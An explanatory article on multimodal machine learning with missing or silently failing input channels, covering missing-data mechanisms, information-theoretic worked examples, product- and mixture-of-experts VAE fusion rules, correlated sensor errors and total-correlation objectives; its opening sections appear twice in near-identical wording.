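# Representations that stay informative when some input channels are missing at test time

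## What it means for a channel to be missing

In multimodal learning, one model learns from several kinds of input at once, such as video with sound, or camera images with laser range measurements. Combining inputs usually helps because each instrument records something the others miss, but it also makes the model depend on inputs that may not arrive. Sensors break, networks drop packets, hospitals skip costly scans, and users refuse access to the microphone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey 354 papers on the problem in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*. They mention NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, whose inclinometer failed after extreme temperature swings. NASA applied a software patch that changed how the navigation algorithms initialised.

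Let X1 to XM stand for M input channels that carry data about the same situation; many papers call them modalities or views. An encoder, usually a neural network, maps the inputs to a latent representation Z, a list of numbers (or a probability distribution over such lists) on which every later step of the model relies. A decoder maps Z back to a channel. Y is whatever one wants to know about the situation, for instance whether there is a pedestrian on the road. On a given occasion, only a subset A of the channels delivers data, and the encoder must compute Z from that subset. The main questions are how much information Z still carries about Y and what kind of training keeps that amount high.

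### What the training data contain

Sometimes every training example includes every channel, and channels go missing only once the model is in use. *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* calls this the complete training setting. Here the designer can delete a channel from a complete example and compare the model's answer with the one it gives when every channel is present. If the designer never does this, the model receives its first incomplete input after deployment.

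## What it means for a channel to be missing

Multimodal learning is machine learning in which one model learns from several kinds of input at once, such as video with sound, or camera images with laser range measurements. Combining inputs usually helps because each instrument records something the others miss, but it also makes the model dependent on inputs that may not arrive. A sensor may break, a network may drop packets, a hospital may skip a costly scan, or a user may refuse access to the microphone. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 354 papers on the problem and mentions a case from Mars, where the inclinometer of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter failed after extreme swings of temperature and NASA patched the software to change how the navigation algorithms initialised.

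Let X1 to XM be M channels, or streams of input about the same situation; many papers call them modalities or views. An encoder, usually a neural network, maps the inputs to a latent representation Z, which is a list of numbers or a probability distribution over such lists. Every later step of the model relies on Z. A decoder maps Z back to a channel. Y is whatever one wants to know about the situation, such as whether there is a pedestrian on the road. On a given occasion, only a subset A of the channels provides input, and the encoder must compute Z from that subset. The questions are how much information Z then still contains about Y, and what kind of training keeps that amount high.

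### What the training data contain

Sometimes every training example includes every channel, and channels go missing only once the model is in use. *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* (2024) calls this the complete training setting. Because the examples are complete, designers can delete a channel from one and compare the model's answers with and without it. If they never do this, the model first receives an incomplete input after deployment.

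*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) represents a missing channel with a null symbol, which in practice can be a masking token, a stream of zeros or a learned placeholder. It compares a model trained and tested on both text and images, one trained and tested on text alone, and one trained on both but tested on text alone. In 26 of 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, the models ranked in that order, from best to worst. Removing the images lowered the jointly trained model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. The text-only model also had no images and still did better, so lost information cannot be the whole explanation; joint training had made the model rely on images.

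In many collections, the training data already have gaps. *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* (2024), a study of video and sound from body-worn cameras, uses separate rates of missing channels for training and testing, with a training rate of zero meaning complete training data. Wu and colleagues report that in severe cases up to 90% of examples lack a channel. Such gaps rule out many remedies. Most distillation methods, in which a student model with partial input imitates a teacher model with full input, need complete examples for the teacher, and methods that learn to regenerate a channel's raw data need examples of that channel.

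In a third arrangement, older than the other two, the designers know from the start which channel will be absent in use, and they record it during training only because it may improve what the model learns from the other one. Speech researchers, for example, can record the movements of the tongue and lips along with the sound, then build a recogniser that uses only the sound. The approach goes back to Harold Hotelling's canonical correlation analysis of 1936, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other. Becker and Hinton applied the idea to neural networks in 1992, and in 2011 Ngiam and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct both channels from the one that would be available later.

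*Correlational Neural Networks* (Chandar, Khapra and colleagues, 2015) joined the two lines of work. In its example, a profanity detector trained on film subtitles could still run on the video of a clip without subtitles if both views led to the same representation. The network computes one code from both views and sets an absent view to zero. Training minimises three reconstruction errors, using the code from both views, from the first alone and from the second alone, and rewards correlation between the two single-view codes. It can also use examples with only one view. Wang, Arora and colleagues (2016), in *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning*, compared such objectives on image, speech and text tasks with the second view absent at test time. Correlation-based objectives tended to beat plain reconstruction, and a combination of the two did best on most tasks. Their intuition was that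 reconstructing the second view from the first may be hard, while predicting some function of it may be easier and perhaps enough. Later theory took up the question of how much of an absent channel a representation has to preserve.

### Missing, noisy and silently wrong

All of this assumes that the model receives a mark of the channel's absence. Real sensors fail in less tidy ways. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a study of smart-home sensors, separate fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from faults that leave it running and producing incorrect data. If x[k] is the proper reading at time step k, the faulty reading becomes:

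- x[k] + ε[k] under high noise, where ε[k] is an unusually large fluctuation;
- x[k] + d(k − τ) under drift, where d changes steadily in one direction from the onset τ;
- a constant s when the sensor is stuck.

The constant may lie inside the normal range, and then no single reading looks wrong.

A noisy channel still delivers values that depend on the situation, but less precisely. A channel fails silently when it keeps delivering wrong values with no sign that it has failed. (Some engineers instead call a sensor "silent" when it has stopped transmitting.) *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) focuses on silent failures in roadside sensors, whose data keep arriving but are corrupt or mistimed. Whether a channel is missing or has failed silently also depends on the software. If a thermometer dies and the model receives a flag, the channel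 is missing. If an intermediate program instead fills the gap with the last value, or with a zero that could pass for a temperature, the failure is silent.

Corrupted and missing channels need different remedies. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) notes that in object detection from cameras and LiDAR (laser ranging), a corrupted sensor may retain some information that the network can use, whereas a removed one leaves none. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses the remaining information by correcting the damaged features before the detector combines them. Its tests with a sensor removed altogether show that the method cannot reconstruct an absent channel.

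The opposite remedy is to discard the suspect channel. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a model for low-altitude wireless sensing, has a small classifier for each channel that labels the input normal or failed, and it suppresses the failed ones. The rest of the model is already trained to work with missing channels. Borhani and colleagues detect faults without labelled failures. Their network reconstructs each sensor's reading from the other sensors and from the recent past, treats a large discrepancy as evidence of a fault, and masks that sensor from then on so that it can detect further faults. Both systems lose any information the faulty channel still carried. They also need channels that overlap, or at least readings that can be predicted from earlier ones, because otherwise they have nothing to check a reading against.

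### Why the channel failed

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, LiDAR and radar faults by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Under the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. Fog is therefore not strictly a sensor fault, though it can ruin the output just as thoroughly. Fog is awkward for a missing-channel method because the data loss it causes is tied to driving conditions, whereas loss from a broken solder joint is mostly unrelated to them.

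Statisticians have had terms for the ways data can be missing since Donald Rubin's 1976 work, and *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) applies them to whole channels. A channel is missing completely at random if its absence is independent of every other variable. It is missing at random, a misleading name, if its absence depends only on observed variables, and missing not at random if its absence depends on something unobserved. The paper's example is a car with video and LiDAR. If the LiDAR cuts out by pure chance, it is missing completely at random. If bad weather disables it and the video shows the weather, it is missing at random. If the cause is temperature, which the video does not show, it is missing not at random.

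Discarding incomplete examples is harmless only when values go missing purely by chance. In the car's case, it removes the extreme weather from the data. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with 10,000 pairs of random bits and a target equal to their logical AND. On complete data, the two bits predicted the target about equally well, scoring 0.83 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The researchers then let the first bit influence whether the second bit and the target went missing, which happened in half the examples. On the remaining examples, the first bit scored 0.66 and the second 0.93, although the bits' relationship to the target had not changed. Weighting each remaining example by the inverse of its probability of being complete brought the scores back to 0.83 and 0.85, but this correction works only if observed variables explain which values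 go missing.

Tests that delete channels independently at random cover only the easiest of these cases. In the worst case, the hazard that a channel is meant to detect also disables it. Tests of single faults are limited too. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), for instance, injects noise, drift, stuck readings and gaps one at a time, which shows what caused each increase in error but leaves cascading faults out of the score.

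### Information in bits

To say how much a lost channel mattered, one needs a unit. The entropy of Y measures uncertainty about it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. For a two-valued variable with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, the usual shorthand is h(ε). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average:

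I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y carries as much information about X as X does about Y.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same values:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average penalty, in bits, for using the distribution q when p is correct. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution p(x,y) from the product p(x)p(y), which would equal the joint distribution if X and Y were independent. The same comparison for three or more channels gives total correlation.

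Two channels are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, neither says anything more about the other:

p(x1,x2|z) = p(x1|z) p(x2|z)

Equivalently, the mutual information between them given Z is zero. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate this with two microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. The recordings are similar because both contain the speaker's voice. Given the voice, only noise remains in each recording, and the noise in one gives no information about the noise in the other.

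### Three sensors and one bit

Suppose Y is a fair bit and three sensors each report it with a 10% chance of error, independently given Y. One sensor carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits about Y. The divergence is also 0.531 bits, because a reading moves the probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10, and 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531.

Two sensors agree 82% of the time (both right in 81% of cases, both wrong in 1%). When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, in the other 18% of cases, the odds return to 50:50 and a full bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the pair carries 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 bits. With a third sensor, all three agree 73% of the time and are wrong in 0.14% of those cases, while a two-to-one split leaves as much uncertainty as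 a single reading.

| Working sensors | Information about Y | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.531 bits | 10% |
| Two | 0.742 bits | 10% |
| Three | 0.862 bits | 2.8% |

These amounts are upper limits, because no encoder, however well trained, can put more information about Y into Z than the available sensors provide. The amounts for separate sensors can't simply be added, because some of their information overlaps. If two channels are conditionally independent given Y, the pair carries the sum of their separate amounts minus the mutual information between them (Karakasis and Saad). Here that is 0.531 + 0.531 − 0.320 = 0.742.

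In the table, two sensors have the same error rate as one because a second reading never improves the guess. If the readings agree, the guess stands, and if they disagree, the system can only pick one at random. The second sensor is still useful because disagreement shows which cases are doubtful. A system that refers those 18% of cases to a person is wrong in only 1.2% of the rest. With one sensor, every case carries the same 10% risk, so the system cannot tell which ones to refer.

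The two measures rank the losses differently. Going from three sensors to two nearly quadruples the errors and removes 0.120 bits of information. Going from two to one leaves the error rate unchanged but removes 0.211 bits, so the second loss would look harmless if only accuracy were reported. Choi and colleagues therefore warn against treating predictive performance as a substitute for informativeness. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, describes the practical danger that an operator cannot tell well-founded predictions from poorly founded ones when a model stays accurate without a channel but does not adjust its confidence.

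A silent failure can make a model understate its risk of error. Suppose the third sensor sticks at 1, but the model still treats it as working and takes a majority vote. The error rate is 10%, the same as if the model dropped that sensor and used the other two. But whenever the two working sensors disagree, the stuck one breaks the tie, and the model reports a 10% risk of error when the true risk is 50%.

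Log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to the true value. It equals the uncertainty that the inputs leave plus the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the correct ones. Log loss is 0.258 bits when the sensor is flagged as missing and 0.439 bits when the fault goes unnoticed, although the number of mistakes is the same. Subtracting each figure from the initial 1 bit of uncertainty shows that the unnoticed fault reduces the usable information from 0.742 bits to 0.561.

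## Combining whichever channels are present

M channels can be present in 2^M − 1 combinations, not counting the case where all are missing. With 20 channels, a separate encoder for each combination would require more than a million encoders. Most models instead have one encoder per channel. Each encoder outputs a probability distribution over Z, and a fixed rule combines the distributions from the channels that are present. A distribution is more useful here than a single best estimate because its width shows how precisely a channel determines Z.

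### The variational autoencoder

Most of these models are variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE assumes that each observation x is generated in two steps. First, a latent value z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z), which the decoder computes.

Training should make the observed data as probable as possible under the model. The probability of x is an average of p(x|z) over every possible z, however, and for a neural network that average is intractable. Designers therefore maximise a quantity that they can estimate and that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

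ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x)‖p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's output, and E is the average over values of z drawn from it. One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder maps x to a mean and a variance for each dimension of Z.
2. The program draws a value z from that Gaussian.
3. The decoder maps z to a distribution over inputs, and the log-probability of the original x under that distribution estimates the first term.
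4. The program subtracts the divergence of q(z|x) from the prior, which has a simple formula for Gaussians.
5. It adjusts both networks to raise the result.

The first term is high when z contains enough detail to reconstruct the input. The second term penalizes that detail. In one dimension, for example, an encoder output with mean 2 and variance 1 has a penalty of 2.9 bits, so it improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than 2.9 bits.

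The gap between the bound and log p(x) is the divergence of q(z|x) from the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Raising the bound therefore also pushes the encoder towards this posterior.

### Multiplying the distributions

Wu and Goodman (2018), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, extended the VAE to any number of channels with a model called MVAE. They assume that the channels are conditionally independent given Z. The decoder's probability then splits into one factor per channel, and a missing channel simply drops out of the reconstruction term. The same assumption determines how to combine the encoders, since Bayes' rule gives

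p(z|x1,…,xM) ∝ ∏ p(z|xm) / p(z)^(M−1)

Each single-channel posterior already includes the prior once. Multiplying M of them counts it M times, and the division removes the surplus copies. Dividing one Gaussian by another is awkward, though, because the result is a proper distribution only if the divisor is the wider of the two. Wu and Goodman avoid the division by having each encoder output only its channel's own contribution, q̃m, and by including the prior once, as if it were one more channel:

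q(z|xA) ∝ p(z) ∏ q̃m(z|xm), with m running over the available channels A

This is a product of experts. If every factor is Gaussian, so is the product. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is their precision-weighted average:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σm²  and  μ = σ² Σ μm/σm²

Hwang, Kim and colleagues point out in *Multi-View Representation Learning via Total Correlation Objective* (2021) that this is inverse-variance weighting, a classical way of merging sensor readings. The resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of channels. Wu and Goodman treated each face photograph and 18 attributes of the face as 19 channels. The MVAE's encoders needed 10.9 million parameters, whereas an earlier design with an encoder for every combination of channels would have needed 3.6 trillion.

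Many different sets of Gaussians have the same product, so a model trained only on complete examples can learn encoders that are useful only in combination. Wu and Goodman therefore also treat each complete example as several incomplete ones. They sum the ELBO for all the channels together, the ELBO for each channel alone, and the ELBOs for k random subsets. With k = 1, this made 21 terms for the 19 channels.

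Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs* that the summed objective used in this training later turned out not to be a valid bound on the joint distribution. According to Hwang and colleagues, it can also leave the encoders with miscalibrated precisions, a serious problem because the product rule weights each channel by its precision. Their model keeps the product but changes the training objective.

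### Averaging the distributions

Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, replaced the product with an average in a model called MMVAE:

q(z|xA) = (1/|A|) Σ qm(z|xm)

To sample from this mixture of experts, the program picks one available channel at random and draws z from that channel's distribution. During training, a sample from each channel has to reconstruct every channel, so each encoder learns to work alone. But because each sample depends on a single channel, the mixture can't accumulate evidence across channels. Suppose the three sensors, which each report a fair bit with a 10% chance of error, all read 1. The correct probability that the bit is 1 is 99.9%, but a mixture of the three single-sensor posteriors gives only 90%.

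In 2021 Sutter, Daunhawer and Vogt combined the two rules in a model called MoPoE, for mixture of products of experts. It forms the product for every non-empty subset B of the available channels and averages the results:

q(z|xA) = (1/(2^|A| − 1)) Σ_B ∏ qm(z|xm), with m running over the channels in B

Hellinger aggregation, a more recent rule, takes the square root of each density, adds the roots and squares the sum:

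q(z|xA) ∝ (Σ √qm(z|xm))²

Expanding the square gives the sum of the separate distributions, as in a mixture, plus a term 2√(qi qj) for each pair of channels. This term is large only where both channels' distributions assign appreciable probability.

The rules differ in the number of terms that make up the combined distribution:

| Rule | 5 channels | 10 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 5 | 10 | 20 |
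| Mixture | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Mixture of products | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Hellinger | 15 | 55 | 210 |

Training the mixture takes more computation than the table indicates. If the model has to reconstruct every channel from each channel's sample, 20 channels require 400 reconstructions per example. Hwang and colleagues call the exponential growth of the mixture of products intractable when there are many channels.

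### A Gaussian example

Suppose Z is a single number. Channel 1's encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, while channel 2's outputs a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so without the prior, the product has a precision of 5, a variance of 0.2 and a mean of (1 × 2 + 4 × 4)/5 = 3.6.

The mixture weights both channels equally, so its mean is 3. Its variance is 1.625, the sum of the average of the two channels' variances (0.625) and the variance of their means (1). The table gives each rule's mean, with the variance in brackets.

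| Rule | Both channels working | Channel 2 missing | Channel 2 stuck at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3.6 (0.2) | 2 (1) | 16.4 (0.2) |
| Mixture | 3 (1.625) | 2 (1) | 11 (81.6) |
| Mixture of products | 3.2 (1.23) | 2 (1) | 12.8 (61.0) |
| Hellinger | 3.17 (1.35) | 2 (1) | 11 (81.6) |

When channel 2 is missing, every rule returns channel 1's distribution. Under the product rule, the variance rises from 0.2 to 1, and the 95% interval widens from 2.7–4.5 to 0.0–4.0, as it should when the more precise channel is lost. The entropy of the estimate rises by ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. Losing channel 1 instead would raise the variance only to 0.25 and the entropy by 0.16 bits.

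The mixture's variance falls from 1.625 to 1 when the better channel disappears, so an operator monitoring it for lost information would see an apparent improvement.

A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 adds a precision of 1 to the product. The estimate then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.167 with both channels, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 with channel 1 alone. As channels drop out, the estimate moves back towards the prior, and with no channels it equals the prior.

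The last column of the table shows a silent failure. Channel 2's encoder now outputs a mean of 20, still with a variance of 0.25. The product's mean moves to (1 × 2 + 4 × 20)/5 = 16.4, but its variance stays at 0.2 because the variance formula doesn't include the means, so disagreement between channels cannot affect it. If the true value is 2, the estimate is off by 32 of its own standard deviations.

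The mixture does better here because half of its probability stays around 2 and its huge variance shows that something is wrong, though not which channel is at fault. Hellinger aggregation gives the same answer as the mixture because the two distributions no longer overlap. With both methods, two identical distributions combine into the same distribution, so agreement never narrows the estimate.

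A designer can keep the product and add a check on the gap between the two means. If the errors are independent, this gap should have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12. The original gap of 2 is an unremarkable 1.8 standard deviations, while a gap of 18 is 16 standard deviations. The smart-home method of Borhani and colleagues applies the same idea by comparing each sensor with a prediction from the others. The example simplifies by holding the failed channel's variance at 0.25. In practice, an encoder may output almost any variance for an input unlike its training data.

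### Channels that share errors

The product rule treats every channel as independent evidence. Two cameras behind the same fogged windscreen are not independent, and neither are two classifiers that learned from the same mislabelled examples. Suppose two channels each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of their estimates has a true variance of

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.9

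The product gives a variance of 0.5, as it would for independent errors, because it counts the shared part of the error twice. Its 95% intervals contain the true value only 86% of the time. More channels make this worse. With ten such channels, the true variance is 0.82 but the product gives 0.1, so about half of the 95% intervals miss the true value.

Double counting also makes the loss of a channel look larger than it is. When one of the two channels drops out, the true variance rises only from 0.9 to 1, but the product's variance doubles from 0.5 to 1 because it was too low while both channels were present.

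The product assumes that the channels are conditionally independent given Z, and correlated errors violate that assumption. One remedy is to make Z represent the fog as well, since the cameras' remaining errors may be independent once the fog is known. Another is to keep Z as it is and include the correlation in the rule. *Beyond Independence* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACOVA, a method that clusters unlabelled examples when some channels are missing.

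Let C be the covariance matrix of the channels' errors, μ the list of their means and **1** a column of ones. The combined estimate has

variance = 1/(**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**)  and  mean = (**1**ᵀC⁻¹μ)/(**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**)

For the two channels above, this gives the correct variance of 0.9. Each entry of C is ρij σi σj, where the standard deviations σ come from the encoders and the correlations ρ from training. If every correlation between different channels is zero, the formula reduces to the product of experts. CoDE, a 2025 method by Mancisidor and colleagues, uses one correlation for all pairs and chooses it by testing values on labelled data. Xu and colleagues have no labels, so they learn a correlation for each pair along with the rest of the model. The correlation matrix adds 3 parameters for two channels and 21 for six, while the networks have millions.

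They tested ACOVA on six datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of photographs described by several sets of features, clothing images, noisy digits, and bird photographs with captions. The datasets have 600 to 70,000 examples and two to six channels. In each test they deleted channels at random from 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples, always leaving at least one channel per example, and averaged the results over five runs. They report that ACOVA ranked first or second against eight other methods in every setting.

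The ablation compares learned correlations with zero correlation and with five fixed values. These are the clustering accuracies in the easiest and hardest settings:

| Correlation | Digits, 10% | Digits, 70% | Scenes, 10% | Scenes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.504 | 0.443 |
| Zero | 0.917 | 0.781 | 0.486 | 0.414 |
| Best fixed value | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.506 | 0.419 |

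Learning the correlations beat assuming independence every time. A fixed correlation value sometimes did slightly better, but the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the dataset and the missing rate, and choosing it would have required labels.

The largest gain may partly reflect variation between training runs. On digits at the 70% rate, a fixed correlation of just 0.1 already raised accuracy from 0.781 to 0.888, but for two equally precise channels, a correlation of 0.1 changes the combined variance only from 0.5 to 0.55. The training term that keeps the combined distribution close to each channel's own mattered more than the correlations. Without it, accuracy in that setting fell to 0.609.

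The paper also handles missing channels incorrectly. Its formula inverts the full covariance matrix and then blanks out the missing channel's entries. If one of the two channels in the example above is missing, this gives a variance of 0.36, but the remaining channel's variance is 1. Its error would have a variance of 0.36 only if the missing channel's error were known. As printed, the formula makes the model more confident when a channel is lost. Removing the missing channel's row and column before inverting the matrix gives the correct answer.

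In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues used two copies of the same clothing images as channels and added noise to one copy or the other. The learned correlation fell as the noise increased, as expected. It also fell as more data went missing, even without noise, although identical images should produce identical errors no matter how often one is missing. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of shared structure. Whatever the cause, the learned correlation does not depend only on how far the errors coincide. The four measures in the main tests all evaluate the clusters, so they do not test whether the combined variances are right.

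### Limits of multimodal autoencoders

The mixture and the mixture of products learn to handle missing channels by reconstructing all the channels from only some of them. Daunhawer and colleagues proved that this limits how well such a model can fit the data. If the model encodes subset B with weight ωB, its training objective stays below the average log-probability of the data by at least

Δ = Σ_B ωB H(channels outside B | channels in B)

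Each entropy is the information in the hidden channels that cannot be inferred from the visible ones. A caption does not determine the background of a photograph, so a decoder that has only the caption's z can at best produce an average background. Δ depends only on the data and the weights, so larger networks or longer training cannot reduce it.

With two of the one-bit sensors, one reading leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the other, so Δ is 0.680 bits for the mixture. It is 0.453 bits for the mixture of products, which encodes both sensors together a third of the time. A third sensor raises these figures to 1.269 and 0.797 bits. Daunhawer and colleagues show that Δ generally grows with each added channel unless the new channel is largely redundant.

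A product that always encodes every channel has a Δ of zero, but then nothing trains its encoders to work separately. Wu and Goodman's subset training falls outside the theorem because each subset reconstructs only its own channels. As a result, no term in the objective directly trains one channel to predict another, as *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (2022) observes. The paper also describes a complementary fault in mixtures, which can ignore variation when many values of one channel correspond to a single value of another, as when many images share one label.

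Daunhawer and colleagues trained more than 400 models to see whether the limit matters in practice. One of their datasets, PolyMNIST, has five image channels that show the same digit on different backgrounds. They scored generated images by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. On PolyMNIST, the mixture and the mixture of products scored more than 60 points worse than VAEs trained on a single channel. On photographs of birds with captions, they scored about 30 points worse. The product without subset training matched the single-channel VAEs.

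Image quality matters less for keeping Z informative, since a model can lose the background and still identify the digit. Coherence is more relevant because it measures whether an image generated for a missing channel shows the same digit as the channels that are present. On PolyMNIST, the mixture and the mixture of products were more coherent than the product. When the researchers shrank the digits and moved them to random positions, independently in each channel, every model failed. Most of the generated images contained no digits, although the models could usually reconstruct a digit from its own image. Shi and colleagues had reported that their mixture met all four of their criteria for a good multimodal model, including coherent generation of one channel from another, but they had tested it on easier data.

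*Multimodal Variational Autoencoders for Semi-Supervised Learning: In Defense of Product-of-Experts* (2021) disputes the view that averages suit multimodal data better than products. It points to two newer models that use products and can handle several complex channels, even when the training data are incomplete.

Several later models split the latent representation instead of changing the rule. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) describes MMVAE+, by Palumbo and colleagues, which gives each channel a private latent variable for details such as the background, alongside the shared Z. The model uses the private variable only when reconstructing a channel from itself. When it predicts that channel from another one, it replaces the private variable with random values, so the shared Z no longer has to account for details that the other channel doesn't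 contain.

Zhang, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multimodal Generative Modeling*, tested how well this works on a version of PolyMNIST in which each digit sits in a random quadrant of its image. The digit is the same in all five channels and the quadrant is not. They trained classifiers to read both facts from the shared latent variable and averaged the accuracy over the channels:

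| Model | Digit (chance 10%) | Quadrant (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMVAE | 49.2% | 79.8% |
| MoPoE | 53.6% | 75.1% |
| MMVAE+ | 38.2% | 35.5% |
| IDMVAE | 98.3% | 27.1% |

MMVAE and MoPoE mostly stored the quadrant, which doesn't help predict what another channel shows. MMVAE+ removed most of the quadrant information but retained even less about the digit. IDMVAE, the model of Zhang and colleagues, starts from MMVAE+ and adds two training terms. The first increases the mutual information between the shared variables of different channels, and the second removes overlap between the shared and private variables. Without the first term, accuracy on the digit dropped to 11.1%, barely above chance, even though the model still combined its channels by the same rule.

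## Total correlation as a training objective

What the encoders store in Z depends on the training objective; the rule for combining channels does not determine it. One family of objectives is based on the dependence among the channels. If a camera's images and a microphone's sound vary together, something in the situation probably affects both, and Z should contain information about it.

### Dependence among many channels

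Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960 as a measure of dependence for any number of variables. It is the sum of the channels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xm) − H(X1,…,XM)

Total correlation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the channels' joint distribution from the product of their marginal distributions, so it is zero only if all the channels are independent.

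In the earlier example of three one-bit sensors, each sensor reads 0 half of the time, so the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. The readings 000 and 111 each have a probability of 36.5%, and each of the six mixed patterns has a probability of 4.5%, so the joint entropy is 2.269 bits. The total correlation is 3 − 2.269 = 0.731 bits.

Total correlation doesn't show how the dependence is arranged among the channels. Three exact copies of a fair bit have a total correlation of 2 bits, and any one of them determines the other two. If two channels instead carry independent fair bits and a third carries whether the two differ (the exclusive or, XOR), the total correlation is 1 bit. But any two of these channels are independent, so a system left with only one has no information about either of the others.

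### The dependence that Z explains

*Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) turned total correlation into a learning principle called CorEx. The method searches for latent factors that leave as little dependence as possible in the data once the factors are known. In one test, it recovered the "big five" personality types from survey answers.

The dependence that remains once Z is known is the conditional total correlation:

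TC(X|Z) = Σ H(Xm|Z) − H(X|Z)

If it is zero, Z explains all the dependence among the channels. The amount that Z explains is the difference between the two quantities, and grouping the entropies gives it a simpler form:

TC(X) − TC(X|Z) = Σ [H(Xm) − H(Xm|Z)] − [H(X) − H(X|Z)] = Σ I(Xm;Z) − I(X;Z)

A bit in Z that three channels share adds 3 to the sum and 1 to the subtracted term, a net gain of 2. Conditional total correlation is never negative, so the reduction any Z achieves is also a lower bound on TC(X), as *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (2022) points out.

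Suppose first that Z is Y in the three-sensor example. Each sensor carries 0.531 bits about Y and together they carry 0.862, so the reduction is 3 × 0.531 − 0.862 = 0.731 bits, which is the whole total correlation. An encoder can achieve the same reduction without access to Y by computing the probability that Y is 1 given the readings, then drawing a random bit with that probability. The drawn bit has the same statistical relationship to the sensors as Y does.

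*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) describes CorEx as an unsupervised version of the information bottleneck, a method that keeps the information in the input about a target and discards the rest. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018) implements the principle with an encoder and a decoder. Its objective closely resembles the ELBO of a VAE, but it explicitly requires the representation Z to be informative about the input. If Z is independent of the input, it scores zero because it explains none of the dependence among the input variables.

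### Where the objective falls short

Other choices of Z can do as well as Y, or nearly as well:

| Z | Σ I(Xm;Z) | I(X;Z) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, or a bit drawn as above | 1.593 | 0.862 | 0.731 |
| Copy of all three readings | 3 | 2.269 | 0.731 |
| Majority vote | 1.691 | 1 | 0.691 |
| Copy of the first reading | 1.640 | 1 | 0.640 |

A representation Z that copies the whole input maximizes the objective, because once the input is known, no uncertainty about it remains, and so no dependence among its channels remains. But copying does not prepare a model for a missing channel. The objective is defined for Z computed from the complete input and has no term for what the encoder should output when a channel is missing.

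The last row is more worrying because an encoder that ignores two of the sensors still gets 88% of the maximum. If the first sensor fails, that encoder has nothing left to encode. An encoder can therefore score high on this objective while relying entirely on one channel.

Another weakness is that the exact objective neither rewards nor penalizes keeping private information, which only one channel contains. Suppose Z also stores 10 bits of background noise that only the microphone records. The microphone's term in the sum and I(X;Z) both rise by 10 bits, so their difference, the reduction in total correlation, stays the same. If Y depends on a detail that only one sensor can record, some other part of the training has to preserve that detail.

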